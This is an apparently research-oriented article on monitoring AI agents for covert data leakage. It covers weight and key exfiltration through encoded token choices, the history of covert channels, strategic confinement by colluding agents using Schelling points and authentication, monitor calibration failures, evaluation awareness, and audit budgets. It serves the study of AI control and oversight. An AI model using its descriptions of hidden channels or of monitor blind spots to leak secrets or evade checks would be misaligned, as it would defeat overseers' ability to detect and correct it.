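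The lack of false alarms in 1,000 streams is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the streams for a model reuse the same 250 responses. With the honest responses in their original order, though, the highest total on any model was 0.2 bits, far below the 7.6 needed for an alarm. The 1% guarantee also requires the prompts, hardware and software to stay as they were during calibration. If users began asking for a different kind of text, benign mismatches could become more common and cause false alarms.

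In both tests, the accomplice needed to see the model's token probabilities. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them, and Google has marked the relevant settings for Gemini 3 models as deprecated. Withholding the probabilities would block the codes in these tests, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that slower codes could work without them.

### A key or a terabyte

The tests suggest that a leak of around 0.01 bits per token, or one bit every 100 tokens, can go undetected for at least 250 responses. Whether that is slow enough to protect a secret depends on the secret's size.

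| Secret | Size | Tokens needed at 0.01 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 25,600 |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits | 800 trillion |
| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 500 billion bits | 50 trillion |
| The same weights, compressed 100 times | 80 billion bits | 8 trillion |

At the response lengths seen in the tests, 25,600 tokens is about 60 to 120 responses. A monitor that replayed one response in 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of checking any of them. On most of the models tested, the key could leak before the monitor raised an alarm, even if it replayed every response.

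The weights are about 31 billion times as large as the key. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports how many tokens Google said in 2025 that its AI products were processing. At that rate, 800 trillion tokens is about 19 days of Google's entire AI traffic. The article cautions that the figure mostly reflects computing effort. It probably also includes text that the models only read, which can't leak anything, so the theft would take longer. The accomplice would also have to collect all the responses.

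Compression makes the theft of weights more practical. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times, because a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can use a lot of computation to restore the model afterwards. In their main test, they cut a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They also suggest, on less direct evidence, that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160 times. They base this estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on how well the restored model performs.

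Brown and colleagues assume that a defender has a fixed chance of detecting the theft each day. If that chance were 1%, a theft lasting 100 days would succeed 37% of the time. Compressing the weights 16-fold would shorten the theft to about six days and raise the success rate to 94%. A monitor that pools evidence doesn't have a fixed daily chance of detection, because a faster leak gives it more evidence per day. Compression still helps the thief against such a monitor, because the thief tampers with fewer responses and so leaves less evidence in total.

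An operator can also cap the total amount of data that leaves the server. The cap limits theft even if the monitor fails, because no encoding can send more bits than the channel carries. But the server has to send its customers a lot of text, so the cap can't be very low. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its responses concisely and then compressed them, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. If a smaller model outside the secure area decompressed the text, the operator could set the cap about 30 times lower. Stealing the weights would then take much longer, but any cap high enough for ordinary answers would still let a 256-bit key out.

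## Does a limit on leaked bits limit the harm?

A leakage budget that protects model weights may not protect an encryption key. Security engineers have faced this problem since the 1970s, when they tried to stop programs on shared computers from leaking their users' data.

### Lampson's bill

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, and the confinement problem is how to prevent it from passing any of that data to the service's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the owner has to receive a bill, and the service can encode data in the amount.

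Suppose the bill can be any amount from $100.00 to $109.99. There are 1,000 possible amounts, so each bill can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If bills must be in whole dollars, only 10 amounts remain and each bill carries at most 3.3 bits. Lampson expected that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Getting to zero requires what he called masking: the customer works out the bill, and the service can only accept or refuse the job, as with a purchase order. (The service must decide before it sees the data, or its decision could itself carry a bit.)

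A program can also signal by changing how heavily it loads the computer, which other programs can notice. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for routes like this, which nobody intended to carry information. He pointed out that if a program has any effect on the system, however small, a suitable code can use it to send data reliably. The operating system could hold the program to a fixed pattern of activity, but that may be expensive. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a cheaper alternative.

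### The Defense Department's thresholds

The US Defense Department quantified this idea in the Orange Book, its criteria for secure computer systems, first published in 1983. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* contains three thresholds.

| Capacity of the channel | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Treat as high | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
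| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slowing such channels further could be very costly |
| Above 0.1 bits per second | Be able to record the channel's use, where possible | Administrators can then detect and correct serious leaks |

To apply these thresholds, developers had to estimate the capacity of each channel. Gligor (1993) explains how in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US government's National Computer Security Center. The estimate assumes the worst case, with no noise, no other programs running, and no time lost synchronising the sender and receiver. Other programs can cut the rate by up to about 75%, but developers can't rely on that.

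The simpler of two methods measures how long each bit takes:

capacity ≈ 1 / (T_set + T_read + 2 × T_switch)

T_set is the average time the sender needs to change something that both programs can observe, and T_read is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit. T_switch is the time the computer takes to switch between the two programs, which it does twice per bit. For one channel in the Secure Xenix operating system, these times added up to 3.05 + 12.1 + 6 = 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.3 bits per second.

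This formula assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often. A more exact method, by Jonathan Millen, counts N(t), the number of different messages that fit into a time t:

capacity = limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows

In the Secure Xenix example, sending a bit took about 18 milliseconds in three of the four situations and 30 in the fourth. A code that avoids the slow situation can reach 47.6 bits per second. The improvement is small here, but it grows when some signals take much longer than others.

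Both methods give a rate for one channel. A program that uses several channels at once can leak data at their combined rate, although the criteria didn't require developers to consider this. Some channels transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear, so a limit on the sustained rate doesn't cover them even if the amount is large.

### One rate, two secrets

The thresholds depend on terminal speeds and engineering costs, not on what might leak. Gligor acknowledges that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second aren't based on any specific policy, and gives two examples of why the application matters.

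The first is a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each containing about 2.1 million bits. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would leak one image about every 200 seconds. After an hour, it would have leaked less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect such prolonged use. Gligor considers this channel tolerable.

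The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that remain in use for eight hours. A channel carrying 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before it has fully leaked. The suitable limits for the two systems differ by a factor of five million.

Proctor and Neumann, in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), objected to tolerating slow channels. If the secret is the answer to one crucial yes-or-no question, a channel carrying a millionth of a bit per second would leak it in less than 12 days. They accepted slow leaks mainly where secrets expire quickly, as some military information does. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, also argued that capacity alone is not enough to judge a channel, and proposed adding a "small message criterion".

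### Why average bits can mislead

Counting the total bits leaked, instead of the rate, solves only part of the problem. The usual measure of leakage is mutual information, which is an average, and an average can conceal a serious risk. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), demonstrates this with two short programs. Suppose the secret is a random 256-bit key:

- The all-or-nothing program checks whether the last three bits of the key are all zero. If they are, it outputs the entire key. Otherwise it outputs the number 1.
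- The partial program always outputs the last 33 bits of the key.

The all-or-nothing program leaks 32.2 bits on average, because it reveals 256 bits one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. The partial program leaks 33 bits, which is slightly worse by this measure. But an attacker who sees the output of the all-or-nothing program has a one in eight chance of knowing the key, while the partial program leaves 223 bits to guess.

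Smith proposes measuring leakage by how much it helps an attacker guess the secret in one try. Before seeing anything, the attacker's best guess is the most probable value of the secret S, and the chance that it is right is

V(S) = max p(s)

After seeing the output X, the attacker picks the most probable value given that output. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of being right is

V(S | X) = Σ p(x) max p(s | x)

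where the maximum is over s for each x. The min-entropy of the secret is −log₂ V(S), and the min-entropy leakage is the amount by which the output reduces it:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [V(S | X) / V(S)]

Each leaked bit, measured this way, doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the secret.

| | All-or-nothing program | Partial program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 32.2 bits | 33 bits |
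| Chance of guessing the key | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2²²³ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 253 bits | 33 bits |

Unlike a cap on average leakage, a strict cap on the number of possible outputs also limits min-entropy leakage. A program with only N possible outputs can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most N. Lampson's bill with 1,000 possible amounts can therefore raise that chance at most 1,000-fold.

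Even a strict cap on leaked bits must be well below the length of the secret if the attacker can test many guesses. If 200 bits of a 256-bit key leak, 2⁵⁶ possibilities remain, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all.

Min-entropy leakage can also be the same for programs that pose different risks. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits. Both leak about 253 bits. If the attacker can make several guesses, the second program is more dangerous because it always leaves only eight possibilities. If a wrong guess triggers an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse because its output shows the attacker when it is safe to guess.

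Leakage per question can also be a poor guide to the total. By Smith's measure, asking whether the secret equals a given number leaks one bit, and so does asking whether it is larger than that number. But twenty questions of the first kind can distinguish only 21 cases, which is 4.4 bits, while twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind can distinguish about a million, which is 20 bits.

### Strategic confinement

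An attacker may not need the whole secret. Someone who learns the one damaging diagnosis in a medical record could do most of the harm, even with almost no chance of guessing the rest.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that capable AI agents could exploit this. The argument takes Lampson's setting and changes what the service and its owner can do:

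1. The customer can't calculate the bill and can check only that it looks plausible. The remaining guarantee is an upper limit on leakage, equal to the capacity of each bill times the number of bills.
2. The service and the owner are agents that can reason about each other. Their shared knowledge of the world gives them Schelling points, which are choices that stand out so clearly that two parties can settle on them without discussion.
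3. The data includes a short but very damaging fact, and both agents recognise it as the obvious one to communicate.
4. The service therefore doesn't have to tell the owner which fact it is sending. It sends only the answer, which may take a single bit.
5. The limit on leakage still holds, but reducing it may leave the worst possible harm almost unchanged.

Suppose a record has 10,000 yes-or-no entries and one of them is the damaging diagnosis. A program that leaks one entry at random reveals the diagnosis one time in 10,000. A sender that has to identify the entry as well as give its value needs about 14.3 bits. If the sender and receiver already know which entry matters, one bit is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

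Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The condition on capacity is too weak as stated. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has one bit of entropy, so a total capacity of half a bit would satisfy the condition, but the receiver could still guess the answer correctly 89% of the time. With 0.1 bits, the receiver could be right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives a safer requirement, that the channel must carry "almost no information" about the fact.

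Ordinary software can also be a strategic sender, because a malicious programmer can design it to leak the most damaging fact. Proctor and Neumann's warning about a single yes-or-no answer applied to such programs. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already had ways to weigh leaks by their value to an attacker. The new concern is that AI agents could choose the fact themselves after seeing the data. Developers also can't write a complete specification of an agent's behaviour for a customer to check.

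### Where a limit still protects the secret

Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits on leaked bits often work when harm is spread over many bits. Model weights, for example, are enormous even after compression. No small part of them is worth much alone, so a thief can't get around the limit by choosing the most damaging bit.

The same system may hold secrets that are much shorter. In Gligor's satellite example, a fast leak of crop images is tolerable, but information about where the images came from may be more sensitive. Gligor suggests processing that information separately with trusted software. An operator can similarly keep encryption keys and diagnoses away from an agent that doesn't need them, and set the leakage limit according to the data the agent can still access.

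Replacing a secret regularly, such as by changing an encryption key every hour, can also make a slow leak harmless. A lasting yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has a disease, can't be replaced, so the relevant limit is on the total leaked over the whole period in which the fact matters.

### Do agents gain more from capability than overseers?

Schroeder de Witt also argues that this problem gets worse as AI improves. More capable agents should be better at building hidden channels, coordinating and choosing what to send. Overseers should also get better at monitoring, testing and reducing the channels' capacity, but agents could respond by disguising their messages, authenticating them and concentrating on the most damaging fact. Authentication would defeat tests in which an overseer poses as one of the agents, because the other agent could recognise the impostor.

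This asymmetry doesn't follow from the rest of the argument, which shows that reducing capacity may not reduce harm, but not that better monitoring is equally ineffective. A monitor that detects a hidden channel could stop the agents before they act on what they have learned. Perfectly hidden messages couldn't be detected from the text alone, but they require special conditions. Schroeder de Witt also notes that no existing scheme for hiding messages offers a general guarantee against a monitor that deliberately alters the messages.

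A more capable overseer could also remove the assumption in the first step. The bill can carry a secret because the customer can't check the exact amount. If a trusted model could calculate the correct amount, the customer could use Lampson's masking again and reduce that channel's capacity to zero. Replaying a language model's response with the same random numbers works similarly, although numerical noise leaves a little capacity.

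Shared knowledge can help the overseer too. If a diagnosis is so obviously damaging that two agents would choose to leak it without discussion, an overseer with the same background knowledge can probably identify it in advance and withhold it. The agents have a stronger advantage when their choice depends on a private convention learned in training. But if they disagree about which fact to send or how to encode it, the receiver may learn nothing useful. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably made the same choices in coordination games, but reports no experiment in which agents used this ability to select and leak a damaging fact.

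When an agent must see the damaging fact and some leakage is unavoidable, an operator can still limit what the receiver can do with that fact. Suppose a second agent sets insurance prices, and a trusted program rejects any price that doesn't follow a published formula. If the formula doesn't use the diagnosis, the second agent couldn't charge the patient more even if it learned the diagnosis.

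## How far can an estimated number of bits be trusted?

The formulas so far take the distributions P and Q as known. A real monitor has to estimate both from examples, so the number of bits it reports may be wrong.

### What a clean record can certify

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms in 125 benign runs. If its true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)¹²⁵, which falls to 5% when q is 2.4%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 2.4%. After n independent clean runs,

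upper limit on the false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it to estimate the risk of complications they had not yet seen.

An alarm's certified bits are the bits it is worth when the operator assumes the highest false-alarm rate that the data allow. Here that rate is 0.024, so one alarm is worth at most log₂(1/0.024), or 5.4 certified bits, even if the monitor always raises an alarm on misbehaviour. Gao (2026) calculates the first row of the table below in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates the number of clean cases in the third row.

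| Clean benign runs | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | Most that one alarm can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| 125 | 2.4% | 5.4 bits |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| About 3.1 million | About 1 in a million | 20 bits |

Each additional bit doubles the number of clean runs needed. A single false alarm among the 125 runs would raise the limit to 3.7% and lower the certified evidence to 4.7 bits.

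A clean record can also be due to luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none in a test of 313. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 has the same chance of raising no false alarms in 313 runs.

The runs must also be independent, and a large dataset may contain few independent samples. Gao tested a monitor that read a model's activations before each action in a web browser. The test data contained 2,237 actions, but the calibration set had only 23 independent benign task templates. Certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29 templates, so the monitor had no valid threshold and Gao's procedure left it switched off.

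Estimating a full likelihood ratio is harder than estimating one rate. When Sadhuka and colleagues cut their calibration data to 100 labelled runs, the estimated ratios became noisier. The false-alarm rate stayed within the target, but both it and the detection rate varied more.

### When tasks, models or speeds change

A certified rate applies only to work like that in the calibration set. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a filter that flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles text the agent has retrieved. Close resemblance can mean the agent is passing on planted instructions. Xiao set the threshold so that the filter flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On new request templates, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol.

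With 69 false alarms in 192 for Sol, an alarm can supply at most 1.5 bits of evidence. For Luna, the filter flagged only one of the 19 replies that carried a working planted instruction to later agents, so an alarm was slight evidence that a reply was harmless (−0.6 bits). Part of the problem was that the 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates. With n = 24, the formula above gives an upper limit of 12% on the false-alarm rate, which is above Luna's 8% but below Sol's 36%.

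Gao found a smaller shift on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. Two monitors with thresholds certified for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. A gap as large as the first monitor's would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

The model can change as well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on two small models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for whether a model would refuse a request were the least fragile.

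Even a change in an agent's speed can make a monitor unreliable. Some monitors keep a running score that fades with a half-life set in seconds. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, June 2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent through a monitor with a half-life of 150 seconds, varying only the time between actions. With gaps of a second or less, the score crossed the alarm threshold in every run and stayed above it. With gaps of 60 seconds, it crossed in one run, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more, it never did.

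Suppose each action adds 0.1 to the score. At one action per second, the score keeps 99.5% of its value between actions and levels off at about 22. At one action per minute, it keeps 76% and levels off at about 0.4, so no single threshold suits both speeds. A CUSUM that updated once per action, regardless of the time between actions, raised identical alarms at every speed.

Modgil also measured a real coding agent built on a small, fast model and found a median gap of 1.5 seconds, which is within the range that causes near-constant alarms. A later correction limits this finding to the agent tested. A production system using frontier models acted more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the monitor collected too little evidence to become stuck.

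### Errors that repeat

Bits from several alarms can be added together only if the alarms are independent, and false alarms often share a cause. Four independent alarms worth 5.4 bits each would total 21.6 bits, without the need to collect 3 million clean runs. But if an honest agent's task is to scan a network for security holes, every step of the scan may look suspicious for the same reason, and the later alarms add almost nothing to the first.

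*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong estimate of an agent's chance of success, because an earlier mistake may remain hidden and affect everything after it.

One way to measure the loss is to calculate how many independent observations would be equally informative. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is

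n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied this formula to language models used as judges. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were each more than 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss. The effective number of judges measures statistical precision and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

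The same formula can be applied to an agent's steps. Suppose 100 steps each supply 0.1 bits, for an apparent total of 10 bits. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of just 0.05, the 100 steps are equivalent to 17 independent ones and supply 1.7 bits. As the number of steps grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so the total cannot exceed 2 bits. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) derives this ceiling for repeated runs from one starting point, with an example in which 500 runs are equivalent to only five. Correlation between an agent's steps probably weakens as the steps get further apart, in which case the evidence would keep growing, but more slowly than a simple sum suggests.

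### Benign examples from a misbehaving model

The "benign" examples may include undetected misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score and flags a new run if it ranks in the top 0.5% when placed among 1,000 supposedly benign ones. Suppose also that ten of the 1,000 were bad, and that bad runs always score higher than honest ones. A new bad run is then equally likely to take any of the top 11 places, and the monitor flags it only if it takes one of the first five. The monitor therefore catches about 45% of bad runs, whereas it would have caught them all with clean examples.

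Contaminated reference data does not make honest runs more likely to be flagged. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that the false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the bad examples in the data tend to score higher than the good ones. Its experiments on nine datasets showed the same pattern of fewer false alarms and more misses.

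The guarantee can fail if the contamination is adversarial. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a particle physics paper, adds that it can fail if bad examples enter the data used to train the score. Both exceptions matter for covert misbehaviour. If an agent was already misbehaving when its developers recorded its normal activity, a monitor trained on those records may score the misbehaviour as normal.

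### Staged misbehaviour and recognised tests

Examples of misbehaviour are harder to obtain than benign ones, so researchers usually stage them. The agents in Storf and colleagues' tests, for instance, had secret instructions to cause harm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model told to deceive may simply be playing a role, and that one trained to deceive may be acting on reflex. Such models may not resemble one that deceives because it has worked out what its overseers will believe. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues consider several alternatives, including labels taken from the chain of thought and examples from real use, but judge none sufficient alone.

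Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared probes trained on spontaneous deception with probes trained on instructed deception in one older model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, but those trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. When the probes also had to identify the type of deception, those trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they still labelled 99.5% of honest answers correctly. In some of these errors, one type of deception may have been labelled as the other, but an operator who checked only for false alarms would not have found the problem.

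A test may also label examples for the wrong behaviour. Xiao proves that a detector can perfectly rank examples by whether they copy text and still have any AUC from 0 to 1 for detecting whether they spread harmful instructions. Only tests of the harmful behaviour itself can show how well the detector identifies it.

An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The inequalities used earlier for token probabilities imply that, at an AUC of 0.89, a transcript supplies on average at least 0.8 bits of evidence that it comes from a test. Because the models were asked, these results don't show whether they would consider the question unprompted.

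Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, and others in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses anti-scheming training that reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

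### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for limited data is to replace the estimated false-alarm rate with its upper confidence limit, which reduces the number of bits credited to each alarm. A monitor that catches all misbehaviour and has a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% supplies 10 bits per alarm, but after 125 clean runs its operator can credit each alarm with only 5.4. The same approach can cover a monitor learned from data. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves a bound on false interventions by such a monitor, using error margins that allow for every training run.

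If the false-alarm rate varies with the kind of work, the monitor can test against a set of possible baselines (a composite hypothesis) and count only the evidence that holds against all of them. Suppose the example monitor flags between 0.5% and 2% of proper actions. An alarm then gives log₂(60/2), or 4.9, bits of evidence, compared with 6.9 if the rate were known to be 0.5%. Misbehaviour that looks like any of the permitted baselines goes undetected, which is also why the square-root law fails when the baseline is uncertain.

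Averaging evidence instead of multiplying it protects against repeated errors. An e-value is the single-measurement counterpart of an e-process, and an average of several e-values stays valid however they depend on each other. Three alarms from the example monitor supply 17.7 bits if their likelihood ratios are multiplied, but only 5.9, the same as one alarm, if they are averaged. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses e-values to judge agents' decisions when nobody can observe which were right. Its bounds hold for any dependence between decisions and even if the agent is stopped at any time.

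A monitor can also learn what misbehaviour looks like as it goes. In the method of Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the monitor uses past observations to choose a scoring function f that should give high values if something has changed. It then updates its total M after each new observation x:

r = f(x) − average of f over the calibration set

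new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr)

Here λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is exact, no choice of f makes r positive on average. An alarm threshold of 1,000 then guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. In practice, a small error in the calibration average can favour the bet at every step, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although thirty examples were enough in the experiments.

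Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive monitors on data that included clinical notes drafted by AI at a hospital. These monitors detected a known software update much sooner than monitors with fixed scores. But the method needs time to learn, and although Zhou and colleagues measured its detection delay, they give no guarantee for it.

Recalibration deals with changes in tasks or models. In a targeted test, Duan restored all 111 damaged probes by realigning the activations, without new labels. Realignment makes a probe useful again, but certifying its false-alarm rate on the updated model takes a new set of clean runs. Collecting those runs brings back the risk of including misbehaviour in the baseline.

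To avoid that, an operator can take the baseline from a separate source, such as a model the operator already trusts. However, two honest models work differently. If the example monitor flags 1% of the trusted model's actions but 3% of an honest new model's, an alarm provides 4.3 bits instead of the expected 5.9. Alternatively, people can check the existing baseline. Bashari and colleagues check a limited number of the most suspicious examples, such as 50, and remove only those confirmed to be bad. Deleting every suspicious example without checking would remove honest ones too and cause more false alarms. Checking works only if the reviewer can recognise the misbehaviour.

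### False alarms can have guarantees that misses cannot

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms, and some real monitors come close. When *PrefixGuard* (2026) limited an agent monitor to 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 experimental runs produced no alerts at all. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.92 but, at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out planted instructions.

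An operator can guarantee a monitor's false-alarm rate by sampling proper behaviour, provided that future proper behaviour resembles the sample. But the miss rate depends on how the agent chooses to misbehave. If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate, misbehaviour that looks exactly like proper behaviour in everything the monitor records will trigger it only 1% of the time. Without an assumption that rules out such misbehaviour, nobody can guarantee a miss rate below 99%, however much proper behaviour they sample.

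Staged tests support a guarantee only for the kind of misbehaviour staged. If a monitor catches all of 125 staged bad runs, its miss rate for that kind is at most 2.4%, and a lack of alarms gives up to 5.4 bits of evidence in the agent's favour. But if 10% of real misbehaviour is of a kind the monitor never catches, its overall miss rate is at least 10%, and a lack of alarms gives at most 3.3 bits. More of the same staged tests would not reveal this missed misbehaviour. The operator would need a separate argument about what the agent can do and what traces it must leave.

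## How should a fixed amount of checking be spent?

An operator can reduce the chance of missing misbehaviour by checking more actions or by checking them more carefully, and both cost money. If the agent behaves the same way whatever the operator checks, the operator can use statistics to find which checks supply the most evidence for their price. Game theory covers agents that adapt to the checking.

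### Random audits

The simplest policy is to pick actions at random and have an auditor examine them closely. Suppose the auditor examines a fraction f of all actions and recognises a bad one with probability r. The audit then misses any given bad action with probability 1 − f × r. If the agent takes k bad actions and the operator picks each action for audit independently, the chance of missing all of them is that number multiplied by itself k times. Therefore

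chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f × r)^k

The table shows the results of auditing 2% of actions.

| Bad actions | Auditor recognises every bad action | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |

The last column assumes that the auditor's misses are random. If the auditor always recognises some kinds of bad action and never recognises others, an agent that knows this can take only actions it misses and never be caught.

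Audits work well against misbehaviour spread thinly over a long run if the operator keeps auditing the same fraction of actions. Under the square-root law, an agent could hide about 45 bad actions among 10,000, or 450 among a million, from one monitor. A perfect auditor who examines 2% of actions has a 60% chance of catching at least one of the 45 and is almost certain to catch one of the 450. The law doesn't apply to this auditor because a confirmed bad action never occurs under proper behaviour. But auditing 2% of a million actions takes 20,000 checks. If the operator can make only 200 checks in both cases, the chance of a catch falls from 60% in the shorter run to 9% in the longer one.

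Catching a single severe act 95% of the time would require randomly auditing at least 95% of all actions. The operator therefore has to block such acts or review them beforehand, which is practical if they belong to a small, recognisable group. Suppose that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions delete data and the operator can review 200 actions. Reviewing all ten deletions in advance leaves 190 reviews for everything else. This raises the chance of reviewing a harmful deletion from 2% to 100%, and lowers the chance of catching at least one of 50 bad actions elsewhere only from 64% to 62%.

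### Choosing the most informative check

Random audits ignore what the operator has already learned. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted in 1992) extended Wald's sequential test to cases where the investigator can choose each experiment in light of earlier results. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, summarise the rule, which in terms of monitoring works as follows:

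1. Find the hypothesis that best fits the evidence so far.
2. Work out how many bits each check would supply, on average, against each alternative if that hypothesis were true.
3. Choose the check, or the random mix of checks, that supplies the most bits against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.
4. Add the new evidence and repeat until there is enough to decide.

The best check can depend on which hypothesis the evidence currently favours. The example monitor catches 60% of bad actions and flags 1% of proper ones, while a more sensitive monitor catches 99% and flags 40%. If the agent misbehaves at every step, the example monitor supplies 3.0 bits per action against it and the sensitive one supplies 1.2. If the agent is honest, the sensitive monitor supplies 3.0 bits per action in its favour and the example monitor supplies 1.2. Chernoff's rule therefore uses the example monitor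 when the evidence points to misbehaviour and the sensitive one when it points to honesty. Collecting 10 bits then takes about 3.3 actions in either case, compared with about 8 using the wrong monitor.

Chernoff proved that the rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the penalty for a wrong decision grows, the percentage gap between the rule's total loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks to zero. The rule can do worse when there is little evidence. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, acknowledged that it gives a guess based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many. It can therefore start with uninformative checks, and in simulations with error rates of about 5%, a rival method did better. Naghshvar and Javidi address this by starting with checks that separate every pair of hypotheses, and concentrating on the leading hypothesis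 only after confidence in it reaches a set level.

### When checks differ in price

The basic rule accounts for the number of observations but not their cost. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) shows that in a model where an operator can read any combination of sensors, an operator following the rule always reads all of them, because adding a sensor never reduces the information obtained. Chernoff's 1973 review notes that when costs vary, one should use information per unit cost instead.

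Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, worked out what this means when there are several alternatives. For a small permitted error rate δ, they proved that

total cost ≈ log₂(1/δ) × average cost per check / average bits per check

where the bits are again those against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. With only two hypotheses, the operator should simply buy the check with the most bits per unit cost. With more, scoring each check separately can go wrong.

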